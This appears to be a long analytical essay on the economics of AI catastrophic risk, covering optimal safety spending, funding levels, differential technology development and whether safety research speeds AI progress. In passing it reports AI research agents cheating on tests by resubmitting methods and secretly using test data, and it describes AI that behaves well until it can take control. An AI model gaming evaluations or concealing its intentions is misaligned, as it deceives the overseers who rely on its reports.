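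Clancy trusts the superforecasters more than the experts, partly because the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to expect less danger. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of a catastrophe from natural causes such as asteroids, which suggests that they are generally pessimistic. Clancy puts the chance that the experts are right at one in four. Even if they are, Clancy sees an even chance that the key discoveries are already public, and another even chance that faster science would help end the danger. That leaves about a 6 percent chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. Clancy concludes that science policy should pursue faster progress and lower risk separately, with more weight on progress.

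Clancy distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience and so declines to combine that 6 percent with a value for the long-run future, but the calculation is simple. On Clancy's more realistic health model, a year of science is worth about 11 days of the whole world's present wellbeing. If the experts' extinction risk is multiplied by 6 percent, the expected loss exceeds those 11 days when the future is worth more than roughly 2,000 years of present life. On Clancy's figures, it is equally likely that the experts are right about the danger but faster science shortens the dangerous period, and the gain in that case might cancel the loss. For anyone who expects a long future, the value of faster science therefore depends mainly on whether it makes the danger end sooner as well as start sooner.

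Clancy's main model assumes that faster progress doesn't lower existential risk. In the model, the dangerous period ends only when something else, such as advanced AI, transforms the world, so a year of extra science adds a year of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample has the same problem.

Some evidence supports the more hopeful view. Medical research funding roughly follows the number of people each disease kills, and researchers started even more trials on Covid-19 than would be expected from its potential death toll. The experts' forecasts also imply that the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic will fall from 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13 percent later in the century. But a fast response helps only if enough people survive the first attack to carry it out.

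### What decides the answer for a given technology

Suppose a discovery 15 years from now creates a danger that lasts 30 years, until protection arrives, with a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each year. If a lasting speed-up doubles the pace of progress toward both the discovery and the protection, the total chance of catastrophe falls from 14 to 7 percent. If it doubles only the pace toward the discovery, the danger lasts 37.5 years and the chance rises to 17 percent.

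A one-off advance of a year has a smaller effect. Suppose it brings protection forward by a fraction f of a year. An existing danger then ends f years sooner. A future danger begins a full year sooner but ends only f years sooner, so it lasts 1 − f years longer. General progress therefore helps most against existing dangers, and at best leaves the length of a future danger unchanged unless it also improves the protection.

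Nuclear weapons are already a danger, so progress helps if wealth or better monitoring brings disarmament closer. If disarmament depends instead on trust between governments, f may be close to zero. For engineered viruses, f could be close to one if the same biology that makes them possible also produces faster vaccines. But f would be lower if those vaccines have to wait for factories and regulatory approval.

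Much of the danger from a superintelligent AI may come at launch, so the risk depends on how much safety research people have finished by then. If general progress speeds up that research as much as everything else, the danger stays roughly the same. But if some of the research requires years of observing existing systems, developers who launch sooner will know less about what they are launching.

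## How much should be invested in safety?

Jones (2024) asked how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. In a companion paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. The paper starts from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million.

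At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time, at about 5 percent of GDP a year. This is an upper limit, because it assumes the spending would remove the whole risk. Spending that removes half the risk is worth half as much.

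### A one-time danger that money can reduce

In Jones's model, people give up a share of their income for safety every year for ten years. Then they face a single gamble in which everyone may die. The chance of dying is

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(10s)]

where

- δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything,
- φ is the part of that risk that money can remove,
- ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate, and
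- s is the share of GDP that goes to safety each year.

In the central case, Jones sets δ₀ at 1 percent and both φ and ξ at one half. Spending a year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, and no amount of money could bring it below 0.5 percent.

In the central case, the best share of GDP to invest in safety is 15.8 percent a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran ten million simulations with random values, including risks between 0 and 2 percent and lives worth between $5 million and $15 million. The best share averaged 8.1 percent, and in about two-thirds of the runs it was at least 1 percent, which is more than $310 billion a year in the United States. When risks could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything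 we're spending now".

In the other third of the runs, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. However terrible extinction would be, safety spending is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk. In the central case, spending stops being worthwhile if the starting risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if money can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half.

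### An error in the units

Jones's percentages are too high. In the central case, each person pays about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over the decade. In return, their risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing the entire risk would be worth only $100,000 by Jones's own rough calculation.

The March 2025 version of the model sets the value of a life at 180 years of consumption but counts ten years of reduced consumption as only one. The last column of the table shows the results when the same equations count all ten years.

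| Assumptions | Best yearly share of GDP in Jones's model | Best share with all ten years counted |
|---|---|---|
| Central case, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | about 5% |
| 5% risk | about 33% | about 8% |

(Jones doesn't report a result for a 5 percent risk, so both figures in the last row come from applying the equations to it.)

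With the correction and Jones's central guess about how effectively spending reduces the risk, spending is worthwhile for people who care only about themselves if the risk is above roughly 2.4 percent. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though those answers weren't limited to the next ten years. Very large budgets are therefore still defensible, but a 1 percent risk wouldn't justify them on Jones's central assumptions.

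How much to invest depends most on how much the spending lowers the risk. Spending one percent of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 per person, so it breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.085 percentage points. In Jones's central case it lowers the risk by only 0.033 points. But nobody has measured this effect, and the claim that spending a year's GDP would halve the removable risk is a guess.

The formula also assumes that every extra trillion dollars removes the same proportion of whatever removable risk is left, so the first billion can't be unusually cost-effective. In practice, funders can start with the most promising projects, so a program much smaller than 1 percent of GDP could be worthwhile even where optimal spending in the corrected model is zero. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so $1 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk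 by 3 in 10 million.

### How good a guide is Covid?

Jones got the idea for the model from the pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back their activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. At the same ratio, a 1 percent risk would justify giving up about 13 percent of a year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for a decade. This is close to the 1 percent that Jones treats as a minimum, and the calculation doesn't depend on the faulty units.

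Jones doesn't want to rely too heavily on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and few people think the 4 percent was exactly the right amount. In an earlier paper, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

The comparison with Covid has other problems. The 0.3 percent leaves out the deaths that the precautions prevented. Many people also stayed at home to protect themselves from a danger they could see, whereas nobody can lower their own risk from AI by staying at home. Covid shows that a society will accept a large loss of income when people are frightened, but it is weak evidence that voters would accept a similar loss, year after year, for a danger that many of them doubt. On the other hand, Covid mainly killed old people, while an AI catastrophe would also kill children,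 who have many more years to lose.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

The main version of Jones's calculation gives no weight to future generations. It also doesn't require a view about whether progress is good, since even someone who expects little benefit from AI has reason to pay to stay alive.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think this is also the right argument to put to governments. If the loss of future generations matters overwhelmingly, even a minuscule cut in risk can justify extreme sacrifices today, which voters would reject. American agencies already use cost-benefit analysis to judge rules on road safety and pollution, so applying it to catastrophes wouldn't require a new moral outlook.

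They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Starting from Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics, and full-scale nuclear war, they put the chance of one at about 1.85 percent over the next decade. An average American's chance of dying in one is then about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a ten-year program that would cost less than $400 billion. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, the monitoring of sewage for new pathogens, and taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion. They assume that the whole program would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and then calculate its value in four steps:

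1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so the average American's risk of death falls by 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

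About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the program is worth its cost even if benefits to everyone else are ignored. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions very cautious. The benefits are more than 20 times the cost if the program lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, and the calculation uses the Department's main value of life and a 3 percent discount rate.

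The doubtful step is the estimate that the program would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining many versions of the world that fit what we know, and judging that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. In Jones's central case, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points, so they are assuming that money reduces risk more than 20 times as effectively. Their estimate has the advantage of naming the projects, but it is still a judgment.

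The case for spending on safety is strongest for pandemics. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. If spending $32 billion a year cut the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, it would pay for itself. This calculation doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented events. There is no such record for AI, but AI's share of the program is small. Using the same cautious values, $10 billion is worth spending if it has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe.

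The case for safety doesn't justify unlimited spending, because each safety measure makes the others less valuable. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 1 percent risk from engineered pathogens and two measures that would each halve it. The first lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but the second lowers it by only a quarter of a point. They therefore expect that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would remove nearly as much existential risk as one that cared overwhelmingly about the distant future. The main exception is refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization, because these would do little for most people alive today. Governments could still build them if voters wanted to pay. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

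### Why a greater danger might attract less money

People may spend too little on safety even after they accept the danger is real. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that the risk of extinction makes people less patient, and so less willing to pay for anything with distant benefits.

The chance of dying before a benefit arrives matters somewhat less to parents, because their children can still enjoy it, but extinction would kill the children too. In the model, if the population is stable and M is the yearly risk of extinction, a family that cares equally about all its generations values a benefit t years away at (1 − M)^t of what it would be worth today. A benefit 30 years away keeps 97 percent of its value if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, but only 55 percent if the risk is 2 percent. A safety program that takes 30 years to pay off therefore looks much worse to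 people who think the yearly risk of extinction is high.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception: people may support a measure if they believe it will lower the risk. This is a big exception, because safety spending is meant to lower the risk. In Jones's model, a higher starting risk raises the best amount to spend, since there is more risk to remove. The paradox applies mainly to slow projects and to people who think nothing will help.

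The result is theoretical, and Growiec and Prettner don't test whether people who learn about extinction risk become less patient. If people do, campaigners who describe the danger without offering a believable remedy could discourage the safety spending they want.

### What the world spends now

Nobody publishes a complete total for AI safety spending. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, but donors now give much more. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated guide to the main donors, expects giving to be far higher in 2026 than in 2025. According to the bulletin, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025 and is on course for about $350 million in 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder by far,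 is more than doubling its grants.

These amounts partly overlap, but they suggest donors will give roughly $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. That excludes government programs and the safety teams inside AI companies, whose budgets are mostly secret.

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together reported roughly $400 billion of capital spending in 2025, much of it for AI data centers. A billion dollars for safety is 1/400 of that total. It is about 0.003 percent of American GDP, so Jones's minimum of 1 percent would be about 300 times as much.

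Like rival countries, AI companies have a reason to leave safety to others. Jones told Gilson that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that slows down alone loses ground while its rivals keep creating the danger. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders give a similar account and say that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Jones suggests that governments could tax AI chips to fund safety research.

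### What more money would buy

The field couldn't absorb $310 billion next year. Roughly 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 of them on technical research, so that budget would come to about $280 million for each of the 1,100. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than people to work on them. Money can pay to train more researchers, but that takes years.

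Computing power is easier to buy. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that moves some of its computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, without delaying its new models. The modeled risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent under a very pessimistic starting estimate, and from 25 to 14 percent under a milder one. Like Gan's earlier figures on delay, these depend on guesses about how fast safety research works.

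AI systems may also be able to do some of the research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of five AI agents to work on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, making up facts, and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and checked the score, repeating this process for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

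The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers worked on seven of the faults, with up to eight hours each to propose a method for one fault. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

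Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest wasn't equal. The agents could test and improve their ideas, while the people had to submit theirs untested. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

The full cost of an earlier experiment, including model training, was higher. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* puts it at about $18,000 for 800 hours of research, or $22 an hour. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 45 million hours, some 20 times as many as 1,100 people work in a year.

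Those hours are useful only if somebody can tell good research from bad. Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can measure, and even then they caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance, and others secretly used data from the tests. Much safety research has no score. For example, nobody has a reliable test of whether a future system will hide its intentions.

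In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) examined one task of this kind, deciding which research is worth doing. They asked AI models to choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs and compared the answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another human expert. Two other leading models did no better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points, so the ranking of the models means little. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

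Disagreement among the experts may be a bigger obstacle for funders. The 77 percent applies only to pairs of proposals that researchers felt strongly about and scored clearly differently. Before they discussed the proposals with one another, they agreed only 53 percent of the time. If specialists disagree this much about which projects are promising, a funder with a hundred times the money will waste a good deal of it.

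Spending more on safety research can increase risk if the research is bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a case in which AI agents produce convincing safety research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developers then launch a dangerous system because they believe they have made it safe. Jones's formula excludes this possibility because it assumes that more spending always reduces risk at least a little.

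There is reason to spend some of the new money on checking. When Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs, and kept only the judgments the researchers felt strongly about, agreement rose from 53 to 68 percent. The discussions corrected some plain mistakes, such as a researcher having misread a proposal.

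## Can safety research be separated from faster or slower progress?

Good safety research can also raise risk by speeding up progress. If it makes a dangerous technology a better product, companies earn more from it and build the next version sooner. This can happen even when the researchers meant to take no side on how fast progress should be.

### Changing the order of inventions

People who want more safety without a general slowdown usually start from differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom doubted that bans could work, because somebody will probably build anything with a large enough market, and a single breach of a ban could be fatal if the invention is a weapon that copies itself. But governments and funders can influence which inventions come first. In biology, he wanted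 vaccines, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics to arrive early and biological weapons to arrive as late as possible.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this into advice for research funders and regulators. It suggests delaying or halting technologies that increase a particular risk, and prioritizing those that reduce it or do the same job more safely. Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, based partly on that paper, explains the categories of technology to prioritize. A safety technology modifies the dangerous one, like the coded locks that engineers began fitting to American nuclear weapons in the 1960s. A defensive technology, such as an airbag, limits the damage without changing the dangerous technology. A substitute replaces the risky technology, as solar panels can replace coal.

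Solar power also shows that deliberate effort can change when a technology arrives. The price of panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total ever shipped, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90 percent. Governments that paid for panels when they were expensive made the price fall sooner.

Attempts to hold technologies back have worked less consistently. Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities and few people want it, and tend to fail when small groups can build it cheaply in private. If ten laboratories could each build a dangerous device, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly deciding to do so, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will go ahead. Protective projects can benefit from the same effect. If ten funders each have a 20 percent chance of supporting a project, it has an 89 percent chance of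 being funded.

Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, the retitled journal version of their paper, set two conditions for the strategy: someone must foresee a technology's effects, and someone must be able to change its timing. They conclude that both are sometimes possible.

### Detecting a virus and designing one

Suppose the tools to engineer a pandemic virus become cheap in ten years, and a worldwide network for detecting new viruses is ready in fifteen. The world is then exposed for five years. If funders bring the network forward by five years, that gap closes. If all of biology speeds up by a year instead, the gap starts sooner and lasts just as long. Big Think also argues that biosurveillance should be working before the tools for engineering pathogens become cheap and widespread.

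A detection network samples sewage or air, reads the genetic material in it and looks for sequences that shouldn't be there. Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, detecting a virus 30 days earlier leaves health officials with about a thousandth as many cases to contain.

Detection can advance without engineering because the two rely on different skills. Detection mostly requires machines that read DNA, while an attacker needs to write it. But the two do overlap. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Sandberg wants research into screening that does more than compare orders with a list of known pathogens. Someone who studied the improved software could learn what it misses. Even so, its developers can keep the sensitive details private, and the sewage network would be useful against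 natural outbreaks even if no attacker ever appeared.

By contrast, some experiments make a pathogen more contagious in order to study the threat. These may also help vaccine designers, but they create the kind of pathogen that people fear. Sandberg would rather fund vaccines that work against the whole class of pathogens, and better containment for any such experiments that go ahead.

### Defensive acceleration

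Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has done much to popularize this approach. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't automatically lead in the right direction. He calls his philosophy "d/acc", short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

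Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, illustrates decentralized defense with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. People carry pocket air testers, and most buildings filter their air. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, which is enough to make the disease die out without a lockdown order. Buterin wants defenses that don't depend on a central authority because the authority may itself be dangerous or mistaken. His examples include the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid-19 spreads through the air.

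The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if AI that matches people is three years away, and superintelligence another three, there won't be time to build all these defenses, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work. In reply, Buterin proposed making people liable for harm their AI systems cause, and perhaps also companies whose poorly protected equipment is hijacked by an AI. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week, and the approval would cover every chip or none.

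Defensive acceleration is not entirely neutral about the speed of progress, because its proponents want the ability to impose such a pause. They would use it only if there were signs of serious danger.

Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, disputes the idea that responsible companies should race ahead to make AI safe. SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") advises people at AI companies to quit and explain their fears in public. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes it because he wants to preserve what he calls plan C, in which the more careful companies build very powerful AI as early as they can, spend their lead making it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. (Alexander would still prefer a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.) Buterin thinks plan C is in practice the same as openly trying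 to dominate the world with AI. He would rather rely on open access to models, widely distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

His approach has a weakness if AI systems do most of the inventing. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of his reply to a forecast of an AI takeover, one reader noted that the defenses would come from the same AIs that people needed to defend against. Those AIs could fail to invent the most important defense, or produce a poor version of it. This is a good reason to install simple protections, such as air filters, before anyone has to trust an AI to design them.

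### A test that doesn't require a verdict on progress

Someone who funds safety research can ask how much a project lowers risk at a given level of capability, and whether any speed-up it causes adds more risk than that. The net change in risk is

−a + s × b

where a is the cut in risk at a given level of capability, s is the number of months by which the project brings dangerous technology forward, and b is the risk that each of those months adds. A project passes if the total is negative. Only months that nobody else would have gained anyway count towards s.

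Someone who thinks haste is dangerous will give b a high value, while someone persuaded that faster progress shortens a dangerous period may think b is below zero. The table shows the net change in risk, in percentage points, for some hypothetical projects.

| Project | Cut in risk at a given capability | Speed-up | Each month lowers risk by 0.05 | Each month adds 0.2 | Each month adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
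| Monitoring tool with no commercial use | 0.2 | None | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Training method that slightly improves products | 0.5 | 1 month | −0.55 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| The same method, if it starts a boom | 0.5 | 6 months | −0.8 | +0.7 | +5.5 |

Everyone can support the monitoring tool. The training method improves safety more, but only some people should want it, and even fewer should if it starts a boom.

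Plausible values of b vary widely. In Bostrom's example of a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, launching a month sooner adds about 0.17 percentage points to the risk, so the training method could speed AI up by three months before it did more harm than good. In Gan's pessimistic scenario, a company that uses a delay of up to a year for safety research lowers the risk by about 5.6 points per month. At that rate, a speed-up of three days would cancel the method's benefit.

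The test measures only risk, but a speed-up also has other effects, which people value differently. Those effects hardly matter if the future is long. In the earlier example of a 10,000-year future, a net cut in risk of 0.3 points is worth about 290 units if progress greatly improves life, and about 16 if progress makes life worse but still good. Getting progress a month sooner changes either figure by less than one unit. But the test assumes that survival is worth having, so it won't persuade someone who expects the future to be bad.

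The same test applies to Plan C. Suppose a careful company has six months with its finished system before it has to release it, and each of those months lowers risk by one point. The six-point reduction would offset moving everyone's launch forward by 30 months, if each month of earlier launch adds 0.2 points. If each month with the system lowers risk by only 0.3 points, the reduction would offset only nine months. Plan C therefore depends heavily on safety research going much faster once the dangerous system exists, which Bostrom also assumed when he recommended a pause near the end.

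### Does AI safety research pass?

The best-known case is training from human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two video clips looked better. They wanted a way to give machines goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

OpenAI later used the method on language models. In 2022 its raters preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Models trained with the method also made up facts less often. Later that year the same approach helped produce ChatGPT, whose popularity set off a rush of investment in AI.

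Critics complained that safety researchers had helped start a commercial race by developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models using people's ratings of their answers. Paul Christiano replied in 2023 that companies would soon have found something similar, and that holding back would have led to a larger and more sudden jump later. He also thought researchers needed this simple method before they could work on harder problems. The dispute was partly about how much RLHF improves safety, since a model that learns to please its raters may also learn to hide its mistakes. But it was mostly about how much RLHF sped up progress, which nobody can measure because we can't rerun the past few years without it.

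*Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, measured how closely AI safety tests track general capability. It gave dozens of language models a capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then compared that score with their results on each safety test. Many safety tests tracked capability closely, including a popular test of truthfulness. Tests of social bias mostly didn't, and more capable models did worse on a test that penalizes knowledge useful for making weapons.

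A researcher can therefore appear to make progress on safety just by using a better model. Suppose a new model scores 70 on a truthfulness test where the old one scored 60, and its extra capability alone would have brought it to 68. Safety work accounts for two of the ten points. The study's correlation between scores can cast doubt on how much research on truthfulness improves safety, but it doesn't show whether that research speeds AI up.

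Later experiments tested how attempts to improve safety affected capability. *Safety Tax*, a 2025 paper by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer but reasoned less well. A method like that is unlikely to speed up AI progress, but companies also have little reason to adopt it, and it can lower risk only if they do.

In 2026, Chen and colleagues set AI agents to work on safety, and the agents' best methods reduced faults without clearly damaging general ability. This is fairly direct evidence that researchers can improve a model's behavior without giving up capability. But Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether the improved models would attract more customers, and a company could set similar agents to work on making its models more powerful.

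Ideas from research that looks purely protective can also spill over into work on faster progress. In 2022 a Stanford team designing a faster alternative to the standard language model tested its designs on a task drawn from Anthropic's research into how such models work internally. Anthropic's researchers had done that work so that people could check the models. Nobody knows whether the borrowed idea saved any time, or how much.

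There is now reasonably good evidence that safety research can reduce a model's measurable faults, but almost none about how much it speeds up AI progress. A cautious funder should therefore prefer work that does little to increase sales, such as methods for catching an AI that is sabotaging its task.

### When the useful part is the dangerous part

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that helpful and harmful technologies are too closely related for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". The physicist Michael Nielsen quotes him in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) and thinks the problem is especially hard for superintelligent AI.

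One answer is to develop narrow AI quickly and general AI slowly. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, helps biologists but can't run a company or break into a bank. People who want faster AI reply that narrow tools would do far less good. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, which also required an industry that could supply liquid helium. A general AI agent that can do most human jobs could help with every step of such an advance, but its breadth also makes it dangerous.

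This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to get all the benefits of general AI from harmless tools. It is less of a problem for safety research, which can lower the risk without removing the power. A lock on a nuclear weapon makes it harder for the wrong person to set off the weapon, but doesn't reduce the size of the explosion. A monitor that stops an AI agent from copying itself to other computers needn't make the agent worse at designing drugs.

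Nielsen's deeper worry is AI that does exactly what its user wants. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everyone, and a perfectly obedient superintelligence would have helped it greatly. Research that only makes AI more obedient leaves this danger in place, and may increase it. Nielsen therefore wants "coceleration", or speeding up safety along with capability, including protections that lie outside the AI and that the market won't pay for. One example would be a network for detecting viruses, which works whether or not the attacker had help from an AI.

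### Learning from use

Some supporters of faster AI doubt that safety research done in advance can do much. Aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. They think a pause would mostly interrupt this learning. Language models seem to fit the pattern, since each released version has been better at doing what users want.

Wide use reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. If an AI system gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1 percent chance of finding the fault. A billion conversations with the public would produce about a thousand examples.

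But people can learn from a failure only if they survive it and notice it. Smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer built up over years, which gave governments time to respond. An AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control would show no early failures, however many people used it. Testing safety methods on weaker systems may still help, but nobody can be sure those methods will keep working as systems get stronger.

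The argument also supports gradual release better than speed. Sandberg notes that when a technology spreads slowly, people can observe its effects and develop protections in time, as they did with cars. If a new model replaces the old one every three months, engineers may still be studying the faults of a system that hardly anyone uses anymore.

### If safer AI comes sooner

Nielsen argued in 2023 that practical work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, speeds up AI development because it makes the systems more attractive to customers and investors and easier for governments to accept. This effect grows stronger as the research becomes more successful.

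In the extreme case, safety research brings a launch forward without making it any safer. Suppose a company will launch a dangerous system as soon as the risk of catastrophe falls to 5 percent. The risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, so the launch comes after about 13 years. If better research makes the risk fall by a fifth each year instead, the company launches after about six years. People who want progress get it seven years sooner, but the risk at launch is still 5 percent. For people who put safety first, the gain is that there are fewer years in which some other danger could strike.

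If the company would launch in year six regardless, the same research would lower the risk at launch from about 11 percent to 5 percent. Safety research therefore does the most good when competition or a fixed schedule determines the launch date, and the least when safety is the only thing holding developers back. Real companies probably fall in between. A regulator could keep more of the gain by tightening the standard as research improves, for example by requiring a risk of at most 2 percent once 5 percent becomes easy to reach.

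### Telling shields from weapons

The case for investing in safety first assumes that funders can recognize protective work in advance. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) gives reasons to doubt this. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles may feel safer about striking first. Implants that connect brains to computers might help people keep up with AI, or help a company or government control them. A vaccine can help an attacker who protects his own side before releasing the disease. Nielsen finds that well-informed people often disagree about the same technology, with some calling it obviously defensive and others obviously offensive.

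Inventors and governments have also been poor at predicting the effects of new technology. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military use for it, and American engineers used it to help design a stealth bomber.

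Sandberg, who tells both stories, replies that people can sometimes judge a technology's effects well enough in advance. The danger of nuclear weapons was foreseeable from the energy in an atomic nucleus long before anyone built such a weapon. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps, and when a protective tool acts directly on the problem it is meant to solve. Nielsen agrees that some cases are clear, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft. But he thinks people's predictions about the long-run effects of something new are unreliable, and differential technological development requires such predictions.

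Funders don't have to be right every time, but the size of their mistakes matters. Suppose a funder backs ten projects. Seven each lower risk by 0.1 points and three each raise it by 0.1, so total risk falls by 0.4 points. If each harmful project did three times as much damage, total risk would rise by 0.2 points, even though most of the choices were good. A funder can guard against this by rejecting projects that could do great harm if the judgment behind them is wrong, even when they look promising on average.

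Nielsen also wants independent groups to reassess each line of work regularly, because opinions change about which work is protective. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, partly because it could speed up defenses against tiny self-copying machines. Nielsen suspects few people today would call work on superintelligence protective.

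## Where do advocates of progress and of safety agree and disagree?

Funders who want protective inventions to arrive first have to judge technologies one at a time. In public arguments about AI, people often ask instead whether someone is for or against technology. Supporters of faster AI regularly call people who want to slow it down Luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The label fits some of them, but it fits Bostrom and Ord poorly, since they fear catastrophe largely because it would destroy a future they expect so much from.

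### Is technology one thing?

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued in 2023 that enthusiasts and skeptics both commit a "bucket error", treating separate questions as one. Plows, hair clips and computer viruses are all technology, but they do such different things that the record of technology as a whole is a poor guide to a new one. Governments have restricted nuclear and chemical weapons without holding the world back, and Elmore complains that enthusiasts leave weapons out when they list technology's successes. In her view, a future AI could be called a weapon or an "alien mind" as accurately as a technology.

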